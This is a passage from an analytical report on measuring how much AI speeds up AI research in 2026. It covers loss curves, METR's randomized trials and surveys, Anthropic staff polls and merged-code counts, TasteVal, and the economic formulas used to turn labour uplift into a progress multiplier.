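A sevenfold speedup in loss is not a sevenfold speedup in capabilities, because much of the ratio comes from how little OpenAI's loss fell in the earlier period, when its models were improving quickly for other reasons. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, have nearly the same loss. OpenAI made most of its progress between them in the later stages of training, through reasoning models. Since loss barely fell from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, the baseline is close to zero, and dividing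 by it produces a large number.

The data still bear on nostalgebraist's argument. Reasoning training comes after pretraining, so it can't directly explain why pretraining improved so much faster in 2026. The faster improvement looks more like a second break at OpenAI. AI may not have caused that break, since a larger training run or better data could have the same effect.

There are doubts about the curve as well. Mowshowitz relays a concern that it may not correct for a change, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, in how OpenAI splits text into fragments. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, partly because newer models train on more code and OpenAI tests them on code. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov measured 19 open-weight models on code, web text and a mixture of other material. The results on the three were closely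 related, which is some evidence against Ord's point about code, though OpenAI's models could differ. OpenAI also concedes that its test set is small.

Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026), which included its own loss curve. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to basing a limit on it, because it doesn't capture the effect of reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o1, for example, both have a loss near 0.904 but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index, a 15.5-point difference that is as much as Anthropic's own models used to gain in a year. Kaplan also notes that the two companies' figures are not comparable, since each tests its models on its own code. He worries that developers who can't improve pretraining any further will turn to more reinforcement learning, which he thinks "may be a more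 dangerous path".

Ivanov's data give a rough idea of how much a limit on perplexity would slow progress. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, ECI scores rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best open-weight scores rose by 13.3. Later training and other improvements therefore accounted for about 52 percent of the yearly gain, with a 95 percent interval of 35 to 75 percent. If the same held for the leading companies, a strict limit would at most halve the speed of progress. The slowdown could well be smaller, because the developers in Ivanov's sample were free to improve their pretraining and had no special reason to get the most out of later training.

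## Measuring how much AI speeds up the people who build it

METR's guess that AI causes about 80 percent of Anthropic's acceleration would be easier to judge if someone had measured Anthropic's labour uplift, the factor by which AI raises the effective work rate of researchers and engineers. At an uplift of 2, a team with AI does in one week what it would do in two weeks without AI.

The counterfactual for labour uplift is easier to study than a rival's abandoned plans, because researchers can create it by asking people to work without AI. Even so, results from 2025 and 2026 range from a slowdown of about 16 percent to a twelvefold speedup. Much of this range comes from differences in what researchers measured and how, though AI also improved a great deal over those two years.

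### What counts as faster work

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* lists several things that people may mean by uplift. Some may mean how many times faster everyone at a company would have to work without AI to be as productive as they are with it. Others may mean how many times more people the company would need without AI. That number is usually larger, because ten people can't finish in one day everything that one person finishes in ten days. Some mean how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI. Others quote the share of work that AI does, and OpenAI's figure of three days of agent work for every day of human work is closest to this last measure.

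Suppose an engineer works a 40-hour week with AI. She spends 30 hours on experiments that would have taken her 45 hours by hand, and 10 hours on dashboards that would have taken 75. Redoing the whole week by hand would take 120 hours, three times as long. But without AI she would never have built the dashboards. If they are worth only as much as three hours of her ordinary work, the week was worth 48 hours of work by hand, and her uplift was 1.2 rather than 3.

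METR calls the larger figure a change in speed and the smaller one a change in value. The change in value matters more for AI progress but is harder to judge. It can exceed the change in speed when AI makes important work possible. According to Brinsa, one Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas.

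### Trials that take AI away

The most rigorous method is to decide at random when people may use AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that METR ran with 16 programmers, who had contributed to large open-source projects for five years on average. Each programmer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. For each task, a simulated coin flip then determined whether AI was allowed. METR paid the programmers $150 an hour, and they completed 246 tasks that took two hours on average. When they could use AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

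Tasks took 19 percent longer when the programmers could use AI. Beforehand, they had expected AI to cut the time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20 percent. They thought AI had made them 1.25 times as fast when it had made them about 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated its effect on their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Outside experts were further off, with the 34 economists predicting a 39 percent time saving and the 54 machine learning specialists predicting 38 percent.

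The programmers were always free to ignore the AI, so being allowed to use it could hardly have slowed them down if they had known how it affected their speed. They were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. Like the biology forecasters discussed earlier, they predicted outcomes better than they predicted AI's effect on those outcomes. Screen recordings show that with AI they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and checking the results. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions.

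The programmers defined each task before the coin flip, so they couldn't appear more productive by splitting one job into several. Writing more code didn't count in their favour either. When they could use AI, they wrote 47 percent more lines for the same amount of forecast work, so a trial that measured productivity by lines of code would have found a gain.

The size of the slowdown is now mainly of historical interest, since the models tested are several generations old. Becker and colleagues also found signs that the setting was unusually hard for AI, because the programmers knew their code very well and the projects were large, averaging 1.1 million lines. AI may have sped up work on small or unfamiliar projects even then. The finding that people misjudged AI's effect on their own work is probably less outdated, because people have changed less than the models.

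METR started a second trial in August 2025 and reported on it the following February. METR (2026) had recruited 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial, and collected data on more than 800 tasks. This table compares the estimates from both trials, with the change in time converted into an uplift:

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
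| Second trial, returning programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| Second trial, new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

Neither estimate from the second trial is clearly different from zero. METR still thinks AI likely sped programmers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

The main problem was that many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided any task that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which gave people less reason to put up with the inconvenience.

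For example, suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand, and AI shortens seven of them by 10 percent and three by 80 percent. AI then cuts the total time from 20 hours to 13.8, or by 31 percent. If the programmer keeps the three tasks that AI helps with most out of the trial, the measured saving is only 10 percent.

Some programmers were also less likely to finish a task when the coin flip had assigned them to work without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others said that the quality of their work differed with and without AI, which comparing completion times doesn't measure.

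Recording time had also become difficult. Someone who gives a task to an AI agent often works on something else until the agent finishes. If the agent runs for two hours and the programmer spends 20 minutes instructing it and checking its work, the task took either two hours or 20 minutes, depending on whose time is counted, and the measured speed differs sixfold. When several agents run at once, even the 20 minutes may be hard to separate from time spent on other tasks.

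METR thinks the estimates are probably a lower bound for these programmers. It also thinks the selection affected only a minority of people and tasks, which limits the bias. But the missing people were the most enthusiastic users of AI, and they are probably the most similar to the staff of an AI company.

A company could run such a trial on its own staff, but the more AI speeds up their work, the more output it would lose. Banning AI for a random half of tasks would lower output by about 9 percent at an uplift of 1.2, and by 60 percent at an uplift of 4, where each task without AI takes as long as four with it. METR is considering shorter, more intensive trials with better pay, or trials in which it chooses the tasks. It could also assign each person to work either with or without AI throughout. That would stop people from keeping particular tasks out of the trial, but the keenest AI users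 would have even more reason to refuse to take part.

### Asking the staff

A survey is inexpensive and doesn't require anyone to stop using AI. For its February 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic surveyed 16 technical staff about Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model. They estimated that the model raised their productivity by 30 to 700 percent, with a median of 100 percent, or an uplift of 2. Anthropic called these estimates more modest than those from earlier surveys, which had focused on the heaviest users.

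Anthropic relied more on another question in the same survey, which asked whether Opus 4.6, given better tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 respondents thought this was more likely than not.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) finds this weak evidence, partly because the sample was small. Even if the 16 had been a random sample and had all said no, as many as 17 percent of Anthropic's technical staff could have disagreed with them. The answers were also too coarse, because the lowest option was "<50% chance". Someone who thought the chance was 1 percent had to give the same answer as someone who thought it was 45 percent.

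METR also thought the survey's framing might have encouraged low answers. The survey opened with a statement that it was a main input to deciding whether a stricter safety level applied, and the key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Five of the 16 respondents initially gave answers that implied more risk. Anthropic followed up with them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard, but following up only with those five could bias the results toward lower risk.

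One of the five never answered the question directly. METR objected in the summary of its original review that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a negative one. So 11 people placed the chance below 50 percent at first, and 15 did after the follow-up. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report. METR agreed that Opus 4.6 was far from automating research, but mainly because of its own tests and because the model had been in public use for months without any credible report that it had done so.

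These criticisms mostly concern the question about replacing a researcher, but some also apply to the uplift estimates, which came from the same 16 people in the same survey. METR doubts that people can accurately judge AI's effect on their work, given what its first trial found. The framing may have pushed the estimates down, and general optimism about AI may have pushed them up, but nobody knows which effect was larger.

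In April, Anthropic reported a fourfold productivity uplift from Mythos Preview. According to METR, the figure came from a Slack poll of 130 people. A commenter on *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* compared this figure with the average uplift of 2.52 for Opus 4.6 in the earlier survey, and concluded that Mythos Preview was 59 percent better for productivity. But that average depended heavily on one person's answer of 700 percent. Without it, the average would have been about 2.15, and Mythos Preview would have looked 86 percent better. The two groups of staff may also have differed in how much they used AI.

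Redwood Research objected that outsiders couldn't tell what Anthropic meant by fourfold or how much the company believed it. The post's author considered the claim very unlikely if it meant that AI was as useful as having everyone work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. With low confidence, he guessed that the equivalent speedup was about 1.55 times overall and 1.75 times for research engineering. He also thought well-informed Anthropic employees would put the figure closer to 1.5 than to 4.

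The difference matters for forecasts. The author wrote that if he believed in a fourfold uplift in this sense, his median forecast for AI that fully automates coding would move from four years away to about 1.3. He asked Anthropic to publish the question and say how long people had spent answering it. He would rather hear from employees who understand the different meanings of uplift than from a representative sample. That is reasonable if most people answer a vague question with a rough guess, since polling 130 people instead of 16 doesn't remove an error they share. But the people who know the definitions best may also have strong views about how fast AI is progressing, which could bias their answers.

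A METR survey published in May 2026 shows how much the wording of a question affects the answers. Between February and April, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median participant reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked about value in three ways, such as how many copies of themselves without AI their team would have to hire to replace them. The medians ranged from 1.4 to 2. Two of these value questions got different answers, even though METR had designed them to get roughly the same one.

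Looking back, survey participants put their uplift in March 2025 at 1.3. METR's first trial was under way that month, and its programmers were working more slowly with AI than without it. The two groups did different work, so both results could be right, but people may also remember AI as more helpful than it was. If the survey participants overestimated their uplift by the same factor of 1.5 as the programmers in the trial, a reported value of 1.4 to 2 would really be about 0.9 to 1.3. Nobody knows whether the same factor applies to newer models and different workers.

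METR looked closely at seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. It could inspect the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported lower gains than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial, though they may have overcorrected for it. The sample was also unrepresentative, since only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded. The median participant would give up 29 percent of their salary to keep AI for a month, which is consistent with a large benefit, but METR considers this weak evidence, partly because it had Claude estimate the salaries.

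By October 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting far larger gains. Brinsa writes that in informal Slack polls, where people voted with emoji, staff said the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work, on average. METR treated this as very loose evidence. An average of 12 can also come from very different answers, such as nine people saying 5 and one saying 75.

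Some of the rise from 2 to 4 to 12 across Anthropic's three sets of results may come from a change in how people were asked. The first figure is a median from 16 people in a formal survey, and the last is an average from an emoji poll. The models certainly improved between February and October, and uplift very likely rose too, but we can't tell from these figures how much of the sixfold increase came from better models.

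### Counting merged code

Companies also have records of what their staff produce, which don't depend on anyone's memory. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day into the company's shared code as in 2024. The amount was constant from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026, when models could work on their own for longer.

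This timing makes AI the most likely cause of the increase. But the figure counts lines of code, and Anthropic calls it "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Line counts can also miss good work, such as when an engineer replaces 500 lines with 50 better ones.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, examined what else could inflate the figure, such as AI using more lines than a person would for the same function. In METR's first trial, ten programmers who had worked both with and without AI added an estimated 1.83 times as many lines per completed task when they could use it, with an interval of 1.22 to 2.57. If the same held at Anthropic, the eightfold increase would shrink to about 4.4-fold, with a range of 3.1 to 6.6.

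Kwa doubts that longer code explains much more than that. Anthropic's count was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code, and rose to 5.8 and then 8.0 times in the next two quarters. Newer models don't seem to write much longer code than their predecessors, so something else must explain most of the later rise.

Some of the code people write with AI may be barely worth having. Kwa's colleagues at METR have used AI to build a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on one another, and to redo a project's entire statistical analysis for a single check. They would not have done either by hand. Kwa argues that such code has some minimum value. If AI makes a task 25 times faster and a sensible person still thinks it worth doing, the result should be worth at least one twenty-fifth as much as hand-written code that took the effort this task would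 take without AI. That minimum is very low, though, and people may also write code with AI because they enjoy it.

The average also depends on who counts as an engineer. Anthropic includes everyone who has contributed code in the past twelve months. The average falls if salespeople start making small changes with Claude's help, and rises if occasional contributors stop. Kwa thinks the second effect is unlikely to be large.

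The count also leaves out the work that code creates later. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites data from the analytics company Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, individual developers were still producing more with AI, but the time spent reviewing changes, the bugs per developer and the incidents per change had all grown several times faster than those gains. Anthropic's staff may manage this better than the average team, but the eightfold figure doesn't measure that.

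Using a model in which Anthropic's researchers used to spend half their time on code, Kwa concludes that coding agents alone have probably raised their output by a factor of about 2.5. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree. He also calculates that if the amount of merged code was growing exponentially, it would have passed ten times the old level by the end of June. When staff reported in October that they worked 12 times as fast, some may have been thinking about how much code they produced.

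### Comparing a model's experiments with an expert's

AI researchers have to choose which experiments to run as well as write code, and a poor choice wastes computing power however quickly an agent writes the code. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measures how well models make these choices on eight open-ended research tasks. On each task, the model being tested designs an experiment, a coding agent carries it out and reports the result, and the model decides what to try next. The run ends after 40 hours on an H100, a chip widely used for AI, or after 120 hours in total. Every model works with the same coding agent, so the scores should reflect a model's choice of experiments more than its programming skill.

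Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, and used their best attempt at each task as the baseline. A model that matches the baseline score with half the computing power gets a multiplier of 2. The best of the 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much per run as the experts.

The interval is wide because there are only eight tasks. The baseline also depends on how many experts Sherburn recruited. If each expert attempted one task, there were three per task on average. The best of three is usually well above a typical expert but below the best of ten. If one standard deviation in experts' efficiency is a factor of 2, recruiting ten experts per task would raise the baseline by a factor of about 1.6 and lower the model's multiplier from 2.3 to about 1.4. The best researchers at a leading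 company may be even more efficient.

Sherburn also found that the multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then. But the models' final scores have kept doubling about every 14.6 months. Both can be true because progress on a task slows as the easy improvements run out, so a small rise in the final score can bring a large rise in the multiplier. Suppose an expert reaches 72 points after 40 hours of computing, while a model reaches 72 after about 17 hours and finishes at 74. The model has a multiplier of 2.3, although its final score is only two points higher. Whether progress has accelerated therefore depends on the scale used to measure it, as it does with time horizons.

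A company with little spare computing power would care more about the multiplier, because a higher multiplier would let it reach the same result with fewer experiments. A company that wants discoveries its researchers couldn't make at all would care more about the final score.

TasteVal doesn't measure whether a model can choose problems worth working on, because Sherburn gave every model a fixed problem. A model could plausibly be good at designing experiments and still poor at deciding what to study. Anthropic has built a benchmark that comes closer to measuring the choice of problem. It contains 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and scores a model by how often it prefers the same proposal as experienced researchers. Guessing would give 50 percent, and Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with the benchmark's answers only 77 percent of the time, so this kind of judgment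 is hard to score.

TasteVal also compares a model working alone with a person working alone. At a company, people and models work together, and the gain depends on how often researchers hand over decisions that the model makes better than they do. Researchers may also lose time, perhaps a week, when they accept a bad suggestion.

### The measurements side by side

The table gives each result as its source measured it, so the figures are not interchangeable. The direction of bias is whether the result would overstate or understate labour uplift at an AI company at the time.

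| Method | Sample | Result | Likely direction of bias | What it can say about internal deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's first trial, early 2025 | 16 programmers, 246 tasks | Tasks took 19% longer with AI | Probably too low, since the projects were unusually hard for AI | Staff may misjudge even whether a model helps them |
| METR's second trial, from August 2025 | 57 programmers, over 800 tasks | 18% less time for returning programmers, 4% less for new ones | Too low, since people held back the tasks AI helps with most | A rough minimum for some outside programmers, with models that are now old |
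| Anthropic's survey on Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 16 staff | Median uplift of 2 | Probably too high, though the framing may have lowered it | How useful a few staff found one model |
| Anthropic's poll on Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 130 staff | Uplift of 4 | Too high if it means overall work rate | That staff found the model very useful, in a sense Anthropic didn't define |
| METR's survey, February to April 2026 | 349 technical workers, mostly outside AI companies | Value 1.4 to 2, speed 3 | Probably too high, especially for speed | How much the answer depends on asking about speed or value |
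| Anthropic's Slack polls, October 2026 | Number of voters not reported | Average of about 12 | Too high, by an unknown amount | Little beyond staff enthusiasm for an unreleased model |
| Anthropic's merged code, second quarter of 2026 | Everyone who contributed code in the past year | 8 times as much per day | Too high | When AI changed how staff write code, but not how much research they complete |
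| TasteVal, October 2026 | 8 tasks, 24 experts, 20 models | Best model 2.3 times as efficient with computing power | Unclear, since it tests models working alone | Whether a model could direct experiments on a given problem |

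## Converting faster work into faster progress

Even a perfectly measured labour uplift has to be converted into a progress multiplier. If AI made Anthropic's researchers four times as fast, Anthropic's models would improve less than four times as fast, because progress also takes computing power and each improvement makes the next one harder to find. Converting code output into labour uplift raises the same problem. Anthropic's engineers merge eight times as much code as they used to, but they aren't eight times as productive, since coding is only part of the job. Analysts make these conversions with a few simple formulas from computer science and economics, but some of the inputs are little better than guesses.

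### Work that AI does not speed up

Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the overall speedup when only part of a job gets faster. Let *f* be the share of the original working time that went on tasks AI speeds up, and let *g* be the factor by which it speeds them up. The overall speedup *S* is

*S* = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*g*)

Suppose a researcher used to spend half of a 40-hour week writing code, and AI makes her eight times as fast at it. The coding now takes 2.5 hours instead of 20, the other work still takes 20, and she finishes the week's work in 22.5 hours. Her speedup is 40 ÷ 22.5, or 1.78. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, she would still need 20 hours for everything else, so her speedup could never exceed 2. In general, the limit is 1/(1 − *f*), where *f* is the fraction of her original time spent on the work that AI speeds up.

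The law assumes she does the same work in the same proportions as before. In practice, people do more of whatever has become faster to do. A researcher who can code eight times as fast will probably test ideas she would previously have dropped.

### When researchers change what they do

In July 2026, Kwa used Anthropic's eightfold increase in code to estimate how much more research its staff were doing. He began with the Cobb-Douglas function, which economists often use to describe how two inputs combine:

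*Y* = *q*c^*β* × *q*o^(1 − *β*)

Here *Y* is research output, *q*c is the amount of code, *q*o is the amount of other work, and *β* is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If they produce *M* times as much code and the same amount of other work, the labour uplift *U* is

*U* = *M*^*β*

With *M* at 8 and *β* at 0.5, the uplift is 8^0.5, or 2.83. This is higher than the 1.78 from Amdahl's law because researchers here still spend half their time coding and so write eight times as much code. The extra code has diminishing returns, since each doubling raises research output by only 41 percent.

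Kwa set *β* at one half because that was roughly the median answer among people he asked. The choice has a large effect on the uplift, which would be 1.87 if researchers spent 30 percent of their time coding and 4.29 if they spent 70 percent.

### When one kind of work cannot replace another

Cobb-Douglas fixes how well extra code makes up for a shortage of other work. A more general formula, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function, lets this vary:

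*Y* = [*β* *q*c^*ρ* + (1 − *β*) *q*o^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

The new symbol *σ* is the elasticity of substitution between code and other work. When it is close to zero, more of one is useless without more of the other, as with left and right shoes. When it is large, either can replace the other. At *σ* = 1, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas.

If researchers divide their time so as to get the most research done, and *g* is again the factor by which AI speeds up an hour of coding, then

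*U* = [*β* *g*^(*σ* − 1) + (1 − *β*)]^(1/(*σ* − 1))

*M* = *g*^*σ* / *U*^(*σ* − 1)

Setting *σ* to zero turns the formula for *U* into Amdahl's law. The formula for *M* then reduces to *M* = *U*, so with *β* at one half, researchers would never have reason to write more than twice as much code. Anthropic's staff wrote eight times as much, so either code can partly substitute for other work, or they wrote a lot of code that did little for research.

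Kwa took the more favourable view and calculated what each value of *σ* would imply if *M* is 8 and *β* is 0.5:

| Elasticity *σ* | Coding speedup per hour | Share of time spent coding with AI | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift hardly changes from row to row. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers would write eight times as much only if coding had become extremely fast, which would also free most of their week for other work. If code is a good substitute, they would shift most of their time to coding, and a modest speedup per hour would explain the eightfold increase. Kwa thinks *σ* is at least 0.5, because lower values require an implausible coding speedup and hardly any time spent coding. Anthropic could narrow the range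 further by recording how much time its researchers now spend coding.

This stability is partly luck, because the effect of *σ* nearly cancels out when *M* is close to e², or about 7.4, and Anthropic's figure happens to be 8. If code output reached 30 times the old level, the uplift would be 3.5 with *σ* at 0.5 and 8.5 with *σ* at 2. The method will become less informative if code output keeps growing.

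Kwa also tried a version in which AI speeds up routine code much more than important code. In one case, AI makes routine code 22.6 times as fast to write and important code only 2.8 times as fast. Across the cases he found plausible, the uplift was between 2.33 and 2.66. When he also corrected for AI writing longer code, the uplift fell to between 1.84 and 2.08.

All these versions assume that researchers allocate their time to maximise research. They may instead code more because colleagues can see how much they merge. Some of the code also goes into products, which can raise revenue without speeding up research. A colleague of Kwa's at METR objected that modest corrections would undo the result. If AI's code is 1.5 times as long as a person's and about half of it is nearly worthless, useful code increases about 2.7-fold, and the Cobb-Douglas uplift is only 1.6.

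Kwa's estimate may also be too low, because he assumed that AI helps only with code. If AI made all other work 1.3 times as fast, the uplift would rise from 2.83 to 3.22.

### From researchers' output to the pace of progress

Researchers need computing power to find out which of their ideas work. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the Redwood Research post on Anthropic's claim of a fourfold uplift, combines labour and compute with another Cobb-Douglas function:

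*R* = *L*^*α* × *C*^(1 − *α*)

*R* is the factor by which research on algorithms speeds up, *L* is the labour uplift, and *C* is the factor by which the company increases its compute for experiments. Greenblatt's best guess for *α*, the labour exponent, is 0.55.

Better algorithms are also only one source of better models, since companies keep increasing the compute they use for training. If algorithms account for a share *s* of progress and training compute keeps growing at its old rate, the progress multiplier *P* is

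*P* = *s* × *R* + (1 − *s*)

Greenblatt puts *s* at about two thirds. With a labour uplift of 4 and no extra compute for experiments, algorithmic research goes 4^0.55, or about 2.15, times as fast, and overall progress goes about 1.75 times as fast. Kwa's uplift of 2.83 would make algorithmic research 1.77 times as fast and overall progress about 1.5 times as fast. That fits with Anthropic's statement in April that AI's contribution was "well short of" a lasting doubling.

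AI researchers tend to stress compute. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* asked them to imagine having abundant AI labour, and most named the running time of experiments as the main constraint. One said there was already a backlog of experiments. If compute is that hard to replace, the CES formula describes research better than Cobb-Douglas does. With the same labour share and *σ* at 0.5, a labour uplift of 4 would speed up algorithmic research by 1.7 times under CES, compared with 2.15 times under Cobb-Douglas. An uplift of 40 would speed it up by about 2.2 times under CES and 7.6 times under Cobb-Douglas.

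The choice between them therefore makes a moderate difference today, but would make an enormous one if AI took over most research work. Greenblatt thinks Cobb-Douglas is closer to the truth, at least for increases of less than thirtyfold. One argument for his view is that if labor and compute were strong complements, companies would spend a shrinking share of their budgets on compute as chips got cheaper, and that share seems to be growing.

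The split between algorithms and training compute is no more certain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates of software progress by nearly a factor of ten. Much of that progress may also come from better data, or from a few methods that only help in large training runs. In that case, the contributions of algorithms and training compute aren't separate, so we can't simply add them.

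### Ideas that get harder to find

The formulas so far give the pace at the moment when the uplift arrives. To keep up that pace, a company needs more and more research effort, because people find the easy improvements first. A common way to write this is

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *E* / *A*^*b*

*A* is the quality of the algorithms, *E* is research effort (labour and experiment compute combined), *c* is a constant, and *b* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. For *A* to grow at a steady rate, *E* must grow *b* times as fast as *A*.

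Suppose that *b* is 1 and that *A* used to double every year. Effort then had to double every year too, which it did through hiring and new chips. If AI now doubles the pace, *A* quadruples every year, so effort must also quadruple. Hiring and chips still only double effort each year, so AI has to supply the rest. If the labour exponent is 0.5, doubling effort through labour alone takes a fourfold uplift. The company would therefore need an uplift of 4 at the start, 8 after six months and 16 after a year to stay at twice the old pace.

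If *b* is 0.5, the uplift would need to reach only 8 after a year. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concludes that software has probably been improving faster than the research effort behind it has had to grow, which means *b* is below 1. But that conclusion depends on the same uncertain estimates of software progress.

### Working backwards from a doubled pace

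In November, after METR had estimated that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, Cotra ran the calculation in the other direction. She asked how much AI must be speeding up the researchers if it caused the doubling.

Since growth in training compute hadn't sped up, algorithms had to improve at more than twice their old rate to double the overall pace. Cotra thinks the required rate was perhaps 2.5 to 3 times the old one. Greenblatt's formula gives 2.5 if algorithms account for two thirds of progress and 3 if they account for half. Cotra widened the range to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speedup and how much AI contributed to it are uncertain.

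Cotra then assumed that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so *α* is 0.5. If compute stays the same, the labour uplift must be the square of the speedup in algorithms, or between 4 and 9. She also allowed for Anthropic having used up easy ideas at the faster rate for several months, and arrived at an uplift of perhaps 10, which she called very uncertain. An uplift of 10 would be extreme, and Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have matched it by hiring more people, however many it hired.

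Only the doubled pace comes from measurement, and it is itself uncertain. The rest is assumption, and the labour exponent has an especially large effect. Greenblatt considers values as low as 0.3 and as high as 0.7 somewhat plausible. Keeping algorithms at two thirds of progress, and leaving out the allowance for harder ideas, the results are:

| Labour exponent *α* | Progress multiplier from an uplift of 4 | Uplift needed to double progress |
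|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 21 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 6.3 |
| 0.55 | 1.8 | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 2.1 | 3.7 |

So the same doubling could require an uplift of less than 4 or more than 20. Anthropic seems to assume a lower labour exponent than any in the table. In April, it wrote that doubling progress would take about ten times the fourfold uplift its staff had reported. That uplift of about 40 would be necessary only if the labour exponent were about 0.25. Greenblatt was very sceptical of Anthropic's estimate, and said that the AI Futures Project's model would imply a required uplift of about 8.

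Cotra points out that her estimate of 10 is close to the twelvefold speedup that Anthropic's staff reported in October. The agreement is weak support, because the staff figure came from informal polls and her calculation could easily have produced 5 or 20. Her estimate also isn't evidence that AI caused the doubling, because she assumed it did when she calculated the uplift.

### Dividing up the acceleration

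There is more than one way to turn METR's multiplier of 1.9, and its guess that AI causes about 80 percent of the acceleration, into an AI-attributable acceleration. If the contributions add up, AI supplies 80 percent of the extra 0.9, and the pace with AI's contribution alone would be

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72

If the contributions multiply, AI supplies 80 percent of the increase on a logarithmic scale, which gives

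1.9^0.8 = 1.67

The other causes then contribute a factor of 1.9^0.2, or 1.14, and the two factors multiply to 1.9.

A company deciding whether to let its staff use a model needs to know how much faster it progresses with AI than without it, which is a slightly different number. In the additive case, progress without AI would run at 1.18 times the old pace, so AI makes it 1.9 ÷ 1.18, or 1.61, times as fast. The three answers differ little compared with the uncertainty in AI's 80 percent share. If that share were 50 percent, the additive and multiplicative results would be 1.45 and 1.38.

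When causes reinforce one another, no single percentage describes how much each one contributes. Suppose AI alone would make progress 1.5 times as fast, extra experimental compute alone would make it 1.3 times as fast, and both together make it 1.95 times as fast. Taking away AI would remove 68 percent of the acceleration, and taking away the extra compute would remove 47 percent. These shares add up to more than 100 percent because both include the part of the gain that occurs only when AI and extra compute are combined.

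This problem affects METR's estimate directly, because METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them proportionally more compute. If both grow by a factor of *K*, Greenblatt's formula gives a speedup of *K*^0.55 × *K*^0.45, which equals *K*. On a logarithmic scale, labour then accounts for 55 percent of the gain and compute for 45 percent. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, gives the resulting split of the whole acceleration as 44 percent from AI, 36 percent from compute and 20 percent unexplained. A 44 percent share would make AI's contribution to the 1.9 a factor of only 1.33 to 1.40.

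Tadepalli's argument is based on what Anthropic had reason to do, not on a record of how much compute its researchers received. It also assumes that Anthropic can keep getting compute at the same cost, but the company has to buy scarce chips or take them from training and paying customers. If compute becomes more expensive as Anthropic uses more, it will add less and AI's share will be larger. But according to Barlark, Tadepalli found that the cost would have to rise about 2.5-fold with each doubling of compute for AI's share to reach 80 percent. Slow adjustment could also explain a high share, but only if Anthropic had made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year.

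Tadepalli and METR may be counting AI's contribution differently. If Anthropic added compute only because AI had made its researchers more productive, it is reasonable to credit AI with the effects of both the higher productivity and the extra compute. That is probably the right way to count for a decision about internal deployment, because withholding the model would also remove the reason for the extra compute. A government considering a limit on research compute needs to separate the two effects, and Tadepalli thinks the result strengthens the case for such limits.

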